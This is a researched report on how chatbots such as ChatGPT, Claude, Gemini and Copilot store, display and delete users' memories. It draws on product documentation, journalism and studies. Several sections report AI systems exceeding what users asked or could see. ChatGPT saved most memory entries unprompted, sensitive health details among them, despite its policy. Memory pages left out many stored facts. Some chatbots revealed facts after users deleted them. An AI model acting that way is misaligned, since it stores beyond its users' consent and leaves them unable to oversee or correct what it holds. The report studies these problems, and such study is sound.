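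Users who turn memory off for the whole account can choose to pause or reset it. Pausing keeps saved memories, but Claude doesn't use them or add to them, and conversations held during the pause don't enter memory later. Anthropic says that unpausing leaves both ordinary and sensitive memory on, so users may want to check the sensitive memory setting afterwards. Resetting permanently deletes all memories, including those in projects. If the user turns memory on again after a reset, Claude, unlike ChatGPT, starts with no memories.

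Users can also turn memory off for one chat before sending the first message. Claude then does not use memories or search past chats. But the conversation stays in the history, so a later search from another chat can find it.

An incognito chat doesn't appear in the user's chat history or in later searches. Claude doesn't use existing memory in it but still applies the written preferences in the user's profile. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, the company keeps these conversations for 30 days by default and doesn't train on them. Incognito chats aren't available inside projects. Unlike a temporary chat in ChatGPT, an incognito chat can't be turned into a regular one, and the user can't reopen it after closing it.

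Both options require a decision before the conversation starts. Xu and colleagues point out that neither helps someone who realizes halfway through that they have said too much.

### What happens when the user deletes a chat

Suppose a user asks Claude to help them rehearse for a job interview with a competitor, and deletes the chat that evening.

When Claude's memory was a daily summary, deleting the chat also removed the mention of the interview, because Anthropic dropped deleted conversations from the synthesis within 24 hours. Now that memory is sorted by topic, deleting the chat doesn't remove any entry Claude saved about the interview. The entry remains until the user deletes it under Topics or tells Claude to forget it.

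Under the new rule, people can delete hundreds of old chats without losing the preferences and project details Claude learned from them. They can also remove one fact and keep the conversation it came from. A deleted fact should stay deleted longer too, because no daily process rereads the old chats and restores it. It could still return if Claude found it in a search and saved it again.

Many people will assume that deleting a conversation also deletes what the chatbot learned from it. This was true for Claude until July 2026, but now a memory entry can remain after the chat it came from is deleted. A user who finds a puzzling line about a job interview six months later may have no chat left to check it against.

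The change therefore helps users who open their settings but leaves others worse off. To remove a fact completely, users now have to delete both the entry and every chat that mentions it, as OpenAI also tells ChatGPT users to do.

### Moving memory between chatbots

Claude could already import memories from other chatbots when the summary launched in September 2025. Engadget reported that Anthropic added a tool in March 2026 to make this easier. Willison (2026), in *9 posts tagged “llm-memory”*, observed that the feature "is a prompt". The user pastes Anthropic's text into another chatbot, such as ChatGPT, to request a list, with dates, of every stored memory and everything learned from past conversations, in the user's own words where possible. The chatbot must also confirm whether the list is complete. The user then pastes the answer into Claude's settings, and Claude extracts the key information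 and saves it as separate entries.

Information can be lost at either step. The old chatbot may leave things off its list, and if it says the list is complete, that answer is also generated and may be wrong. Claude may then discard personal details unrelated to work, according to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, which still calls importing experimental. For example, Claude might keep the programming languages of a user moving from ChatGPT but drop their children's names, which the user can add by hand.

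Users can export Claude's memories by copying the text in their memory settings or by asking Claude to write them out verbatim. The account's data export also contains them. Comparing that file with Claude's answer can reveal entries that Claude skipped or reworded.

Reading an export is useful even for someone who doesn't plan to switch chatbots. Khemani got ChatGPT to print his profile and found that it listed trips to Thailand and Turkey at overlapping times in 2025. He had discussed both countries with ChatGPT, but he had only considered going to Turkey. This kind of error is easy to spot in a written profile but hard to notice from the chatbot's ordinary answers.

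Gemini can import much more, including a full chat history from ChatGPT or Claude, as Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains. That history could include a health problem the user mentioned in a chat but Claude kept out of memory. After any import, the old service still has its copy, and a correction made in one chatbot doesn't reach the other.

### What an employer can see

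On Team and Enterprise plans, the organization's owners decide whether memory is available, but they can't turn it on for individual members. In most organizations created since October 31, 2026, memory is on by default, and members can turn it off. In older organizations, members have to turn it on themselves.

Anthropic says that an organization's owners can't view or edit an individual's memories. But the organization's standard data exports include memory entries, so an employer can still obtain the text. The exports also include incognito chats, which Anthropic keeps for at least 30 days. Classmethod's *Claude Secret Chat and Data Governance* (2026) reported that the incognito screen shows a warning that the user's administrator can still see the chat. Enterprise audit logs record when an owner switches memory on or off for the organization, but not when a member edits an entry.

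In August 2026, if an organization's owner turned memory off, everyone's entries were immediately deleted. By November, the entries were kept and could be used again if the owner turned memory back on. While memory is off, employees can't view or delete their own entries, but the organization's exports still include them.

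## Gemini and Copilot: memory drawn from a wider account

ChatGPT and Claude get information about their users mainly from what those users type. Google and Microsoft also hold many people's mail, photos, searches or browsing records, and when they let their chatbots use these, the chatbots can have information that the user never gave them. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes standing in line at a tire shop without knowing the tire size or license plate of the family minivan. Gemini found the family's road trips to Oklahoma in Google Photos and took them into account when suggesting tires. It then read the plate number from a picture and identified the van's trim by searching Gmail.

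This saved Woodward, a Google vice president, a walk back to the parking lot, but it also makes oversight harder. People can check a list of saved memories against what they remember saying, but they can't do that with a fact from an old email they have forgotten.

### How Gemini gained access to mail and photos

Gemini's memory began in November 2024 as a list of saved facts, much like ChatGPT's. Android Authority's *Gemini can now remember your love for pickleball* reported that users could view, edit and delete the entries. When Gemini used one, it showed a "Your saved info" label among the sources below its answer, though Google warned that the label sometimes appeared by mistake.

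In March 2025, a month after Gemini began recalling past chats, Google started an experiment that let Gemini use people's Search history. Citron (2025) explained in *Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps* that users had to select "Personalization" from a menu and give permission before Gemini could look at their searches. A banner with a link to disconnect their Search history then stayed on the screen. Google did not offer the experiment in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

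The setting was called "Personal context" when Gemini began learning from past chats by default that August. In Google's example, if a user had discussed the characters in a favorite comic book and later asked for a birthday party theme, Gemini might suggest one based on their favorite character.

Personal Intelligence followed on January 14, 2026, initially for paying subscribers in the United States. It connects Gemini to Gmail and other Workspace apps, Photos, YouTube and Search, and users have to opt in and choose which apps to connect. In March, 9to5Google found the feature on free accounts too, and noticed that the setting for past chats was now called "Memory". By June, Gemini Live, the spoken version, could also use memories and some connected apps, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026). ETV Bharat's *How To Turn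 Off Personalised AI* (2026) reported that, as of late October, Personal Intelligence was still unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria.

Opting in can involve more than one decision. In early 2026, users who wanted to connect Google Photos had to turn on face grouping, pick out their own face, and let Photos estimate missing locations. Personalization from Search and YouTube worked only if Google was saving the user's activity on those services.

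Once connected, Personal Intelligence is on in every new chat, whereas the 2025 experiment used Search history only when people selected personalization. Users can switch Personal Intelligence off for a single chat in the Tools menu, but Gemini may still save that chat and use it to personalize others.

### Context packing

Gemini can't read all of a connected mailbox before answering. *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's technical paper on the system (Venkatachary, 2026), explains that Gemini 3 had a context window of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, and that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed this by orders of magnitude. Google therefore uses context packing, in which software finds personal information that seems relevant to a request, condenses it, and places it in the window.

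The paper's main example is a user who asks for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip. The system first has to distinguish this from a general question, which it would answer faster without personal data. The model then searches the connected apps. It looks for the trip in recent emails, which could supply the hotel booking and the flight's arrival time, and checks past restaurant reservations to see what the user likes. It can also draw on photos, earlier Gemini chats, Search queries and YouTube history.

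Some of these searches use dense retrieval, which represents each passage as a list of numbers so that software can match texts by meaning. A search for "hotel" could then find an email that mentions only "your stay in Lisbon".

This resembles Claude's search of old chats, but it covers far more material and combines several kinds. Because the software makes a new selection for each request, users have no fixed text to review in advance. Woodward says Gemini will try to explain which connected information it used, and users can ask if it doesn't.

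Users can also choose "Try without personalization", which regenerates an answer without the personal data. If the new restaurant list is almost the same, the old reservations probably didn't matter much. The comparison is rough because chatbot answers vary between attempts, but unlike a list of sources, it tests the effect of the data.

Woodward and Venkatachary, both of Google, write that Gemini doesn't train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or Photos library. Woodward says it trains only on limited information such as prompts and responses, after steps to filter or obscure personal data. Venkatachary adds that Google also trains on "summaries, excerpts and inferences" used to answer prompts. Google may therefore train on part of an email that Gemini used in an answer, but not on an email that Gemini never looked up.

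### Mistaking golf photos for a love of golf

At launch, Google warned users about "over-personalization", in which Gemini connects unrelated topics. In Woodward's example, a parent has hundreds of photos taken at a golf course, and Gemini might infer that they love golf, when they love their son and go there for him. Google advises users to correct this by telling Gemini, "I don't like golf."

The photos in this example are accurate and only Gemini's conclusion is wrong, so deleting the photos would make no sense. The parent may not discover the error until Gemini includes a golf resort in their vacation plans. With a saved memory, they could at least have found and deleted the sentence "User loves golf".

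Venkatachary calls one form of this problem "tunnel vision". Gemini might plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them, or suggest only running socks to someone with a marathon coming up. It can also attribute one person's tastes to another. For example, it might recommend more concerts because of a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user bought for their brother's birthday.

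Many of these mistakes happen because an account records events without their context. A confirmation email shows that someone bought a book, but not that they returned it the next day. Gemini may also miss a divorce and suggest an anniversary dinner with the former partner. People who tell a chatbot about themselves usually supply the context too, so memory based on conversations is less prone to such errors.

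Corrections don't always work either. In Venkatachary's example, a user says they don't usually eat steak and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. The paper describes these faults with unusual candor but doesn't report how often they occur.

Google says Gemini aims not to make unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, though it will discuss them if asked. That is a weaker protection than Claude's default, which keeps such subjects out of memory. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the accompanying answers, updated in October, say that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats for personalization when Memory is on.

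### The memory summary

In November 2026, Google began offering a page where users could read and edit what Gemini had learned about them. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page that sorts these details into categories such as relationships, work and interests. Users can rewrite or delete a line directly, or type a request into a box. A separate history lists the changes and when they happened.

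Until then, Gemini users could edit the facts they had asked it to save, but had much less control over what it had learned from their chats. The Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page* mentions complaints on Google's developer forum about having no way to edit or delete individual memories. Users could ask Gemini what it remembered, but Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, found its answers inconsistent and sometimes incomplete. Gemini had been learning from past chats by default for about fifteen months, about as long as ChatGPT users waited for such a page.

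Google said the page was available only to adults in the United States who had a paid Google AI plan, used Gemini in English, and had both Keep activity and Memory on. Memory didn't require a subscription, so under these conditions Gemini could store information about many people who couldn't check what it had stored.

In practice, the page was more widely available. Keverenge and Ellis both opened it on free accounts outside the United States, and Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you* also reported that it worked on a free plan. Keverenge could reach it through a browser but not in the mobile app. It isn't clear whether Google intended any of this. People who read the official conditions may never have looked for the page.

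The summary helps users catch mistakes. TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* reports that Gemini had confused some of the reporter's real interests with experiments they had run on the chatbot. The page appears only in English, which could be an obstacle for some users. Ellis had told Gemini in Afrikaans about having two cats, and the summary listed them in English.

Ellis then typed, "Remove the fact that I have two cats." Gemini could no longer answer how many cats Ellis had, but it retained the fact that Ellis had changed something about cats in the summary. This was one informal test on a harmless subject. If someone removed an epilepsy diagnosis and Gemini retained the fact that they had edited an entry about epilepsy, that would reveal much of what they wanted to hide.

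Even an accurate summary would cover only part of what Gemini can use. If Gmail is connected, Gemini can search the mailbox for details that have never appeared on the page.

### Four settings to manage

Gemini users have to manage saved chats, memory, connected apps and the summary separately. The table combines Google's October 2026 explanations with what reporters found in November.

| Setting | What the user can stop | What stays |
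|---|---|---|
| Keep activity | Turning it off stops Gemini from saving future chats for more than 72 hours | Earlier chats, and any that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years |
| Memory | Turning it off stops Gemini from learning new facts from chats | Facts it has already learned, and the chats |
| Connected Apps | Disconnecting an app stops Gemini from searching it | Information from the app that appears in past chats |
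| Memory summary | Deleting a detail removes it from the summary | The original chat, email or photo, and possibly a trace of the edit |

The Keep activity setting is on by default for adults, and Google deletes saved chats after 18 months unless the user chooses another period. Google may also use these chats to train its models. Turning the setting off disables Memory and disconnects Gemini from Gmail and some other apps. Turning it back on, even just to have a chat history, also restores Gemini's access to the apps the user had connected before.

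Engadget advised readers who turn Memory off to delete the old facts through the summary, but Ellis and Keverenge both say the summary works only while Memory is on. It is therefore safer to edit the summary before turning Memory off.

One mistake about the heavy metal tickets can spread from the receipt in Gmail to a saved chat with Gemini's concert suggestions, and the summary may now list heavy metal as an interest. Gemini can still find the subject in the chat if the user only disconnects Gmail, or in the receipt if they only delete the chat, so Google tells users to do both. They would also need to check the summary. Deleting the receipt may take days to affect Gemini's answers.

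Reporting a mistake can also reduce a user's privacy. Woodward asks users to give over-personalized answers a thumbs-down. But when someone sends feedback with the "Keep activity" setting off, Google collects up to 24 hours of their recent chats, including any content from connected apps. Trained reviewers read feedback, and Google can keep what they review for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

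People can avoid all this for a single question by using a temporary chat. Google keeps the chat for 72 hours but doesn't use it for personalization or training.

### Connected mail and advertising

Google said in October 2026 that it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads, but Search is different. Until October 16, Google's privacy policy ruled out personalized ads based on the contents of Gmail, Photos or Drive. Search Engine Journal's *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (2026) reported that the policy now makes an exception when users let another Google service that shows personalized ads use that data.

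AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of Search, also offers Personal Intelligence. If a user connects Gmail there, Search may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from their mail to choose ads as well as answers. Google says advertisers can't see users' mail or photos, and that it doesn't personalize ads based on health, religion, race or sexual orientation.

NDTV's *Google Might Use Your Gmail And Photos Data For Targeted Ads* (2026) tells users who object that they can disconnect the apps in Search's personalization settings. According to The Hans India's *Google Privacy Policy Change*, information from an email can remain in the user's Search history after they disconnect Gmail or delete the email, so they have to delete that information there too.

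### Copilot and Microsoft's usage data

Microsoft's Copilot saves key details from conversations and uses them in later ones if personalization is on. Users can turn off "Saved memories" in the settings, but Microsoft says this doesn't delete existing entries. To delete those, users have to open "Manage" and choose "Delete all memories".

Copilot's memory also has a source that the user doesn't write. In February 2026, Windows Latest's *Microsoft Copilot Usage Data* reported a new "Microsoft usage data" switch in the Memory settings that lets Copilot use data from the Bing search engine, the MSN news site, the Edge browser and other Microsoft products. BGR's *You Should Disable This Invasive New Microsoft Feature Right Now* added that the switch was on by default.

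Some of this sharing is older than the switch. In April 2025, Windows Report's *Microsoft Edge now gives users control over Copilot AI's training data usage* described a setting that personalized Copilot with Bing and MSN activity. The new switch at least lets people refuse this data separately.

Its description lists products but not the kinds of data Copilot takes from them. BGR understood it to cover browser data from Edge and search history from Bing. Windows Latest couldn't establish whether "other" products included Windows, though Windows didn't appear to be included. Google's Personal Intelligence can reach more intimate material, such as private letters and family photos, but Google asks first. Copilot users who never open the Memory settings may not know that their browsing contributes to its answers.

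Microsoft says that Copilot chats can in turn help personalize Bing, Edge and MSN, so a conversation about a future vacation may affect what a user sees there. Deleting Copilot's saved memories doesn't necessarily undo this personalization.

The controls can be hard to find because Microsoft's directions differ. One support page puts the memory switch under "Personalization", while another sends users through "Memory" to "Personalization and memory".

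In its privacy FAQ, Microsoft advises people not to give Copilot sensitive information that might reveal, for example, their health or religion. People can follow this advice while typing to a chatbot, but it is much harder to follow in a search engine, where someone looking up a symptom has no reason to think about Copilot.

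## Who writes the memories, and whether users check them

Researchers now have good evidence about who writes ChatGPT's memory entries, but almost none about how often users read them. OpenAI told users in 2025, "You're in control of ChatGPT's memory," but the controls help only people who use them, and they matter more if ChatGPT decides most of what to save.

### How researchers counted the requests

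Dash and colleagues studied records donated by 80 people who had been active on ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had held at least 100 conversations with it. The donors obtained their records under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, although about a third of them lived in the United States.

To find the saved memories, the researchers searched for the "bio" tool's confirmations and traced each one to the entry and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the donors, or about 32 per person.

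A script then searched those messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". It found such a phrase before 84 of the entries, or 4%. ChatGPT created the other 96% without any request that the script could detect. Only 25 donors made any such request.

OpenAI's help page in January 2026 said that ChatGPT might save useful details "without you needing to ask". In one example, ChatGPT saved a memory after a user wrote only, "I prefer work life balance."

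### What ChatGPT wrote down

In January 2026, OpenAI's policy was still that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked.

To test the policy, Dash and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o model label each entry using the GDPR's definitions. The model labeled 28% of entries as containing personal data, such as a name or an economic circumstance, and 7% as containing special-category data, the GDPR's term for more sensitive information such as health, religion and ethnicity. About three-fifths of the special-category entries concerned health.

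GPT-4o labeled about 144 of the 2,050 entries (7%) as sensitive. Even if all 84 detected requests had been for sensitive entries, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 more without a request. There seems to be a gap between policy and practice, but its size is uncertain. When two of the researchers labeled 100 English entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time, so the true share of sensitive entries could be well above or below 7%.

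GPT-4o also labeled 52% of entries as psychological, and it agreed with the human labels for this category 93% of the time. Some of these entries are intimate, such as "User has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family". But the definition also covers wishes, goals and preferences, so a preference for short answers would count. Nearly three-quarters of the psychological entries included at least one of these, while only 14%, or about 7% of all entries, included emotions.

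The paper also reports that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users said. That figure is based on word overlap with text that included memories ChatGPT had written earlier, so an entry that repeated an old mistake would score well. When the researchers compared entries only with the message that triggered them, the overlap fell to 47%, partly because some details came from earlier in the conversation.

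A second test, in which GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the conversation, is a better guide to accuracy. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The researchers checked 50 of these ratings and agreed with about 94% of them. One weakly supported entry came from a user who had asked for "bands like Nirvana", which ChatGPT saved as "User likes Nirvana." Some of the unsupported entries may have been correct, because ChatGPT had taken them from uploaded files that the judging model had no access to.

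At these rates, a donor with 32 entries would have one unsupported entry and one or two weakly supported ones. The donor could have found these by reading the list for a few minutes.

Dash and colleagues also built a tool that rewords a message before the user sends it, so that the chatbot has less to save about them. It turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test with 36 messages, the researchers judged about nine in ten answers to be as useful as the answers to the original messages. This wouldn't work for questions that depend on the user's own medical history, but many don't.

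### A larger count in four more countries

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, repeated the count with a much larger group. People living in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their ChatGPT histories in February 2026. After excluding the lightest users, the researchers had about 179,000 conversations from 1,057 people, 766 of whom had saved memories.

Memory events were searched for request phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, with near matches accepted to allow for misspellings. Of 7,051 events, 4.64% were classed as requested by the user.

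This replicates the first result in a new population, so the 4% was not peculiar to a few dozen people in Europe and the United States. Zaman and Hoque used the same keyword approach, with more languages and looser matching, so their study isn't an independent check of the method. If people often ask for memories in words that neither list contains, both studies would miss those requests.

Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* used a different method on what appears to be the same pool of donors. OpenAI's GPT-5 labeled each memory, and only 0.6% showed signs of an explicit request.

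| Analysis | People with memories | Entries or events | Method | Share with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | 65 | 2,050 | Keywords | 4% |
| Zaman and Hoque | 766 | 7,051 | Keywords in four languages, plus near matches | 4.64% |
| Garimella | 766 | 12,112 | GPT-5's judgment | 0.6% |

The last two totals probably differ because Zaman and Hoque grouped entries from the same conversation. The difference in the share of requests is harder to interpret, because keyword matching may count too many messages as requests and Garimella doesn't explain how much of each conversation GPT-5 was given. If it had only the entries, it would have missed most requests.

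### Health details in memory

Zaman and Hoque focused mainly on health. Using an AI classifier, they found health disclosures in 41% of the memory events, compared with 21% of conversations. The 41% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because 62% of these disclosures were details such as age, gender or occupation, and another 17% were habits such as diet or exercise. Symptoms and stigmatized conditions, such as addiction or HIV, accounted for 260 events, or just under 4% of the total.

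The classifier's labels also conflict. It gave 82% of the events the lowest risk score, which was meant for text with no personal health data, so at least 1,600 events must have both that score and a health label. The researchers checked 200 of its decisions and accepted 94% of them. But they had instructed it to assume that any symptom was the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so it could count a parent asking about "a rash that won't go away" as a patient.

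In Zaman and Hoque's study, the classifier rated about 3.6% of both the memory events and the conversations as high or extreme risk, which doesn't support their conclusion that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnoses. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory. This rough comparison suggests that ChatGPT saved symptoms somewhat sparingly, as OpenAI said it would.

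Their concern about timing is more convincing. In one example, with details altered for privacy, ChatGPT recorded that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". That may have been accurate when it was recorded, but the entry doesn't show when the cough began or when ChatGPT should stop assuming the user has it.

In Garimella's analysis, about 65% of the memories contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style, such as "User is learning Python." At the other extreme, ChatGPT had saved the username and password for a database from a student's homework, and 23 memories contained medical records, some with drug names and doses. Garimella did the analysis in a few hours with AI tools and warned that the results might not be fully correct, so the specific examples are more useful than the percentages.

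Garimella also found that more than a quarter of the users had memories containing identifying information about someone else, such as a child's age, a spouse's employer or an ex-partner's behavior. Those people can't open the user's settings to check what ChatGPT has saved about them.

### Unasked and unwanted

The researchers in these studies didn't ask the donors whether they minded the entries, so the 96% figure doesn't show that ChatGPT saves most memories against its users' wishes. Someone who writes "I'm learning Python, so keep the examples simple" has used none of the listed trigger phrases, but would probably be pleased if ChatGPT did the same in the next chat.

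Keyword searches also misclassify some messages. They miss "From now on, call me Sam," which is a request to remember something but contains no listed phrase, and they wrongly count a question about how to save a file. The phrases that Dash and colleagues list are all in English, although 30 of the 65 donors with memories wrote mainly in other languages. That may not have mattered much, since Zaman and Hoque searched in four languages and got almost the same result.

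The main finding would hold even if the script had missed four out of every five requests, because ChatGPT would still have written about 80% of the entries without being asked.

All three analyses cover only saved memories. With synthesized memory, researchers can't trace each statement to a single message to check whether the user requested it. Zaman and Hoque believe ChatGPT's data export no longer includes memory entries. If they are right, outsiders can't use exports to repeat the count on the newer system.

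Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets* and found that most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. The sample is small, but their surprise suggests that many of them hadn't been reading their list of saved memories.

### What users think memory is

Some people don't check their memories because they misunderstand what the chatbot's memory is. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted only for a single conversation. Others thought their chats went into training the model everyone uses. A third group was closer to the truth, describing software that summarizes what they say and stores the important parts. Many, including an AI researcher who had never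 used the feature, said they didn't know how it worked.

These beliefs affect what people do. People who think that closing a chat erases everything have no reason to look for a list of memories, and may share more than they otherwise would. Those who think every message goes into the shared model may see little point in deleting an entry.

Even participants who knew about the controls didn't always use them. One had turned memory on but "never opened the management interface", and complained that ChatGPT announced new memories without saying which ones it used in an answer. Another knew how to delete a memory but doubted that OpenAI would remove it from its database. An audit of five chatbots, described in the next section, shows that such doubts can be reasonable.

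The participants wanted more say when a memory changes. One imagined a warning icon that would show an update and ask whether to accept it. Such a prompt would let people catch mistakes without visiting the settings, but anyone who saw dozens of them would probably start accepting them without reading.

Zhang and colleagues interviewed too few people to estimate how common each belief is. Some of the complaints may not have been about stored memory. One participant said the chatbot kept reworking code according to his first instruction, which could easily happen within a single long conversation.

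### Memories that no longer fit

An accurate memory can become a nuisance when someone's life changes. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* describes Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer and part-time city council member in Utah, who had told a chatbot about his wife and three children. After the couple separated, he told the chatbot so that it would leave his wife out of plans for a trip. It then blamed the divorce when he needed help with a busy schedule, and again when he complained about a bad day at work. He told it that he hadn't wanted its opinion on his divorce "at every chance", but it "wouldn't let go of it".

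The chatbot had the facts right. Del Rosario had supplied the update himself, for a good reason, and deleting it could have led the chatbot to include his wife in the travel plans again. He needed the chatbot to use the information for some purposes and not others, and a delete button can't set that limit. A "Don't mention this again" option would be closer to what he wanted, if the chatbot followed it.

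He had a similar problem after saying he wanted to lose weight. When he asked for restaurants on vacation, the chatbot brought up his diet, which he didn't plan to follow there. He now uses separate chatbots for different parts of his life, and an anonymous mode for sensitive subjects. He still likes that a chatbot remembers his children need car seats, and says it feels good to be seen, even by an AI.

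Other memories are out of date. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of AI companions, describes a participant whose companion still remembered a cold from weeks earlier. Another participant didn't want a passing mood remembered, but said that if it had to be, "one week is enough". A third was role-playing a story in which about two years had passed and a student's grades had improved, but the AI went back to treating the character as a poor student.

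A chatbot can also attach a memory to the wrong person. On a shared account, one person's work on a résumé could lead the chatbot to suggest job-search steps to someone else. Hindustan Times gives the hypothetical example of a parent who asks about a child's ADHD symptoms and, weeks later, receives productivity advice for someone with attention difficulties. The parent might find the advice a little odd but would have no reason to open the memory page.

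Some users avoid these problems by turning memory off. Mike Taylor, a tech consultant in New Jersey, once told a chatbot that he was British, and it later recommended a bar for a "proper pint". He had moved to the United States partly for the dive bars. He now keeps memory off so he knows what is shaping the answers.

These stories show ways memory can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. Journalists look for people with complaints, and a chatbot that remembers correctly gives them little to report.

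### How often users check

No one appears to have published how many users open their memory page, or how many edit or delete an entry there. Hindustan Times reports that many people don't know about the controls or never check them, but gives no number.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, came close to measuring whether users check what a chatbot remembers about them. They had 400 ChatGPT users open their list of memories and report how many it contained. The survey also asked whether people had known about the feature and whether they planned to remove anything. But the paper was about how personalization changes a chatbot's answers, and it doesn't report the responses to these questions. The data that the researchers released might include them, but they would show what people intended to do after a researcher had sent them to the page, not whether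 they check it unprompted.

The closest usage figures are for chats rather than memories. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 people in the United States who used chatbots for emotional support. Each participant considered four of nine privacy controls. Of those shown the option to delete a conversation, 46% said they had used it for a sensitive chat. Of those shown the option to keep conversations out of training, only 14% said they had used it.

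So people do delete things when the control is familiar and next to what they want to remove. But some of the 46% may have believed they had removed everything even though a memory saved from the chat remained.

About one in six participants thought no control could meaningfully protect them. Reviewing a list of memories may seem like a waste of time to someone who believes the company will keep a copy anyway.

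In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use a replica of ChatGPT for tasks such as writing emails. The researchers put private details in the task material and did not tell the students that the study was about privacy. In the first session, none looked for the privacy controls, which included a switch for memory. In the second session, a panel with shortcuts to the controls appeared when students tried to send certain sensitive details. Eight explored the controls and five used at least one.

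The students had less reason to care than they would in real life, because the information wasn't their own and the replica's memory covered only the last seven messages. The panel also always came second, when they already knew the replica. Still, the contrast suggests that people are much more likely to use a control when it appears while they are typing. ChatGPT similarly used to show a "Memory updated" notice after a save, but Zaman and Hoque found in informal testing that it didn't always appear.

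Xu and colleagues found other obstacles among people who had wanted an AI to forget something. Some learned only afterwards that it had kept the information. Others had trouble searching a long list of memories or finding the right conversation, and some did nothing because they didn't know what would work. A few had revealed more than they meant to while distressed, short of sleep or drunk.

A minority of users manage their memories with great care. The forum user who called saved memories a configuration layer in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* used them to store rules for how ChatGPT should revise drafts, handle uncertainty and decide when to ask questions. The 25 donors who asked ChatGPT to save or forget something also helped manage their memories, though their chat records can't show whether they ever opened the list.

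OpenAI could probably measure whether users check their memories. It already counts some of what people do in the settings, as its figure for Health users' permission choices shows. A useful figure for memory would separate people who open the memory page on their own from those who follow a notice, and would include how many find something to correct.

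## An audit of what five chatbots store, show and delete

Users can correct only what a chatbot's memory page displays. In an audit published in November 2026, Jarin and colleagues measured how much these pages leave out and how much a chatbot can still disclose after the user has deleted everything. In June and July 2026, they tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot made by Luka.

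ChatGPT stored about twice as many facts as it displayed, while Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the facts they had picked up in ordinary chats. Two days after the researchers deleted everything they could, ChatGPT and Copilot still answered about a quarter of direct questions correctly. The deletion results are less conclusive than the display results, partly because OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to finish some deletions.

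### Invented people with unusual lives

Jarin and colleagues invented two people, each with 83 attributes in 11 categories, so that they would know exactly what a chatbot had been told and could check whether it had stored it. The attributes ranged from everyday details, such as age, diet and pets, to much more sensitive ones, such as credit score, immigration status, surgery dates and drug use.

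The details had to be unusual, because a chatbot could easily guess that someone likes pizza. The researchers had a language model produce rare but plausible ones, such as a chronic illness uncommon in someone so young. They then used GPT-2, an older model, to check that these details were harder to predict than common alternatives.

OpenAI's o3-mini wrote about 13 conversations for each invented person. In each, the person asked for help with something ordinary, such as drafting an email or negotiating a lease, and mentioned facts about themselves along the way. The messages contained typos and unfinished sentences, but no requests to remember anything. A script typed them into the chatbots' public websites, using free accounts with the default settings.

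The researchers looked for each fact on the product's memory page, if it had one. They also asked the chatbot, "What do you remember about me?" and then, for each attribute, "Do you remember my [attribute]? If yes, tell me exactly." Finally, they tried less direct approaches, such as setting a task that required the fact or urgently demanding it. They call these approaches adversarial, though none required technical skill.

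They asked these questions with all memory on, again after deleting the chat history, and again after deleting both the chats and the saved memories. They waited 48 hours to give the deletions time to take effect. In all, they collected about 3,800 conversations, which took about 400 hours to run.

Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. Its grades matched human labels on 99% of a 500-answer sample. That is accurate enough for most of the results, but the 1% disagreement matters for the smallest ones.

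The researchers had planned to test more products, but Meta AI and Perplexity dropped their long-term memory features during the study, Grok blocked the script, and Mistral's free plan allowed only about 25 messages a day.

### What the memory pages left out

Jarin and colleagues counted a fact as stored if it appeared on the memory page or if the chatbot disclosed it even once in reply to a plain question. They counted after deleting the chat history so that the chatbot couldn't look up the original conversation. The table converts their percentages into numbers of facts out of 83.

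| Product | Displayed on the memory page | Revealed by "What do you remember about me?" | Revealed by questions about each fact | Found by any of these methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |

A ChatGPT user who read the whole page would not have seen 34 of the 67 facts. ChatGPT had stored 91% of the health details and all the facts in several other categories, including finances, life events and drug or alcohol use.

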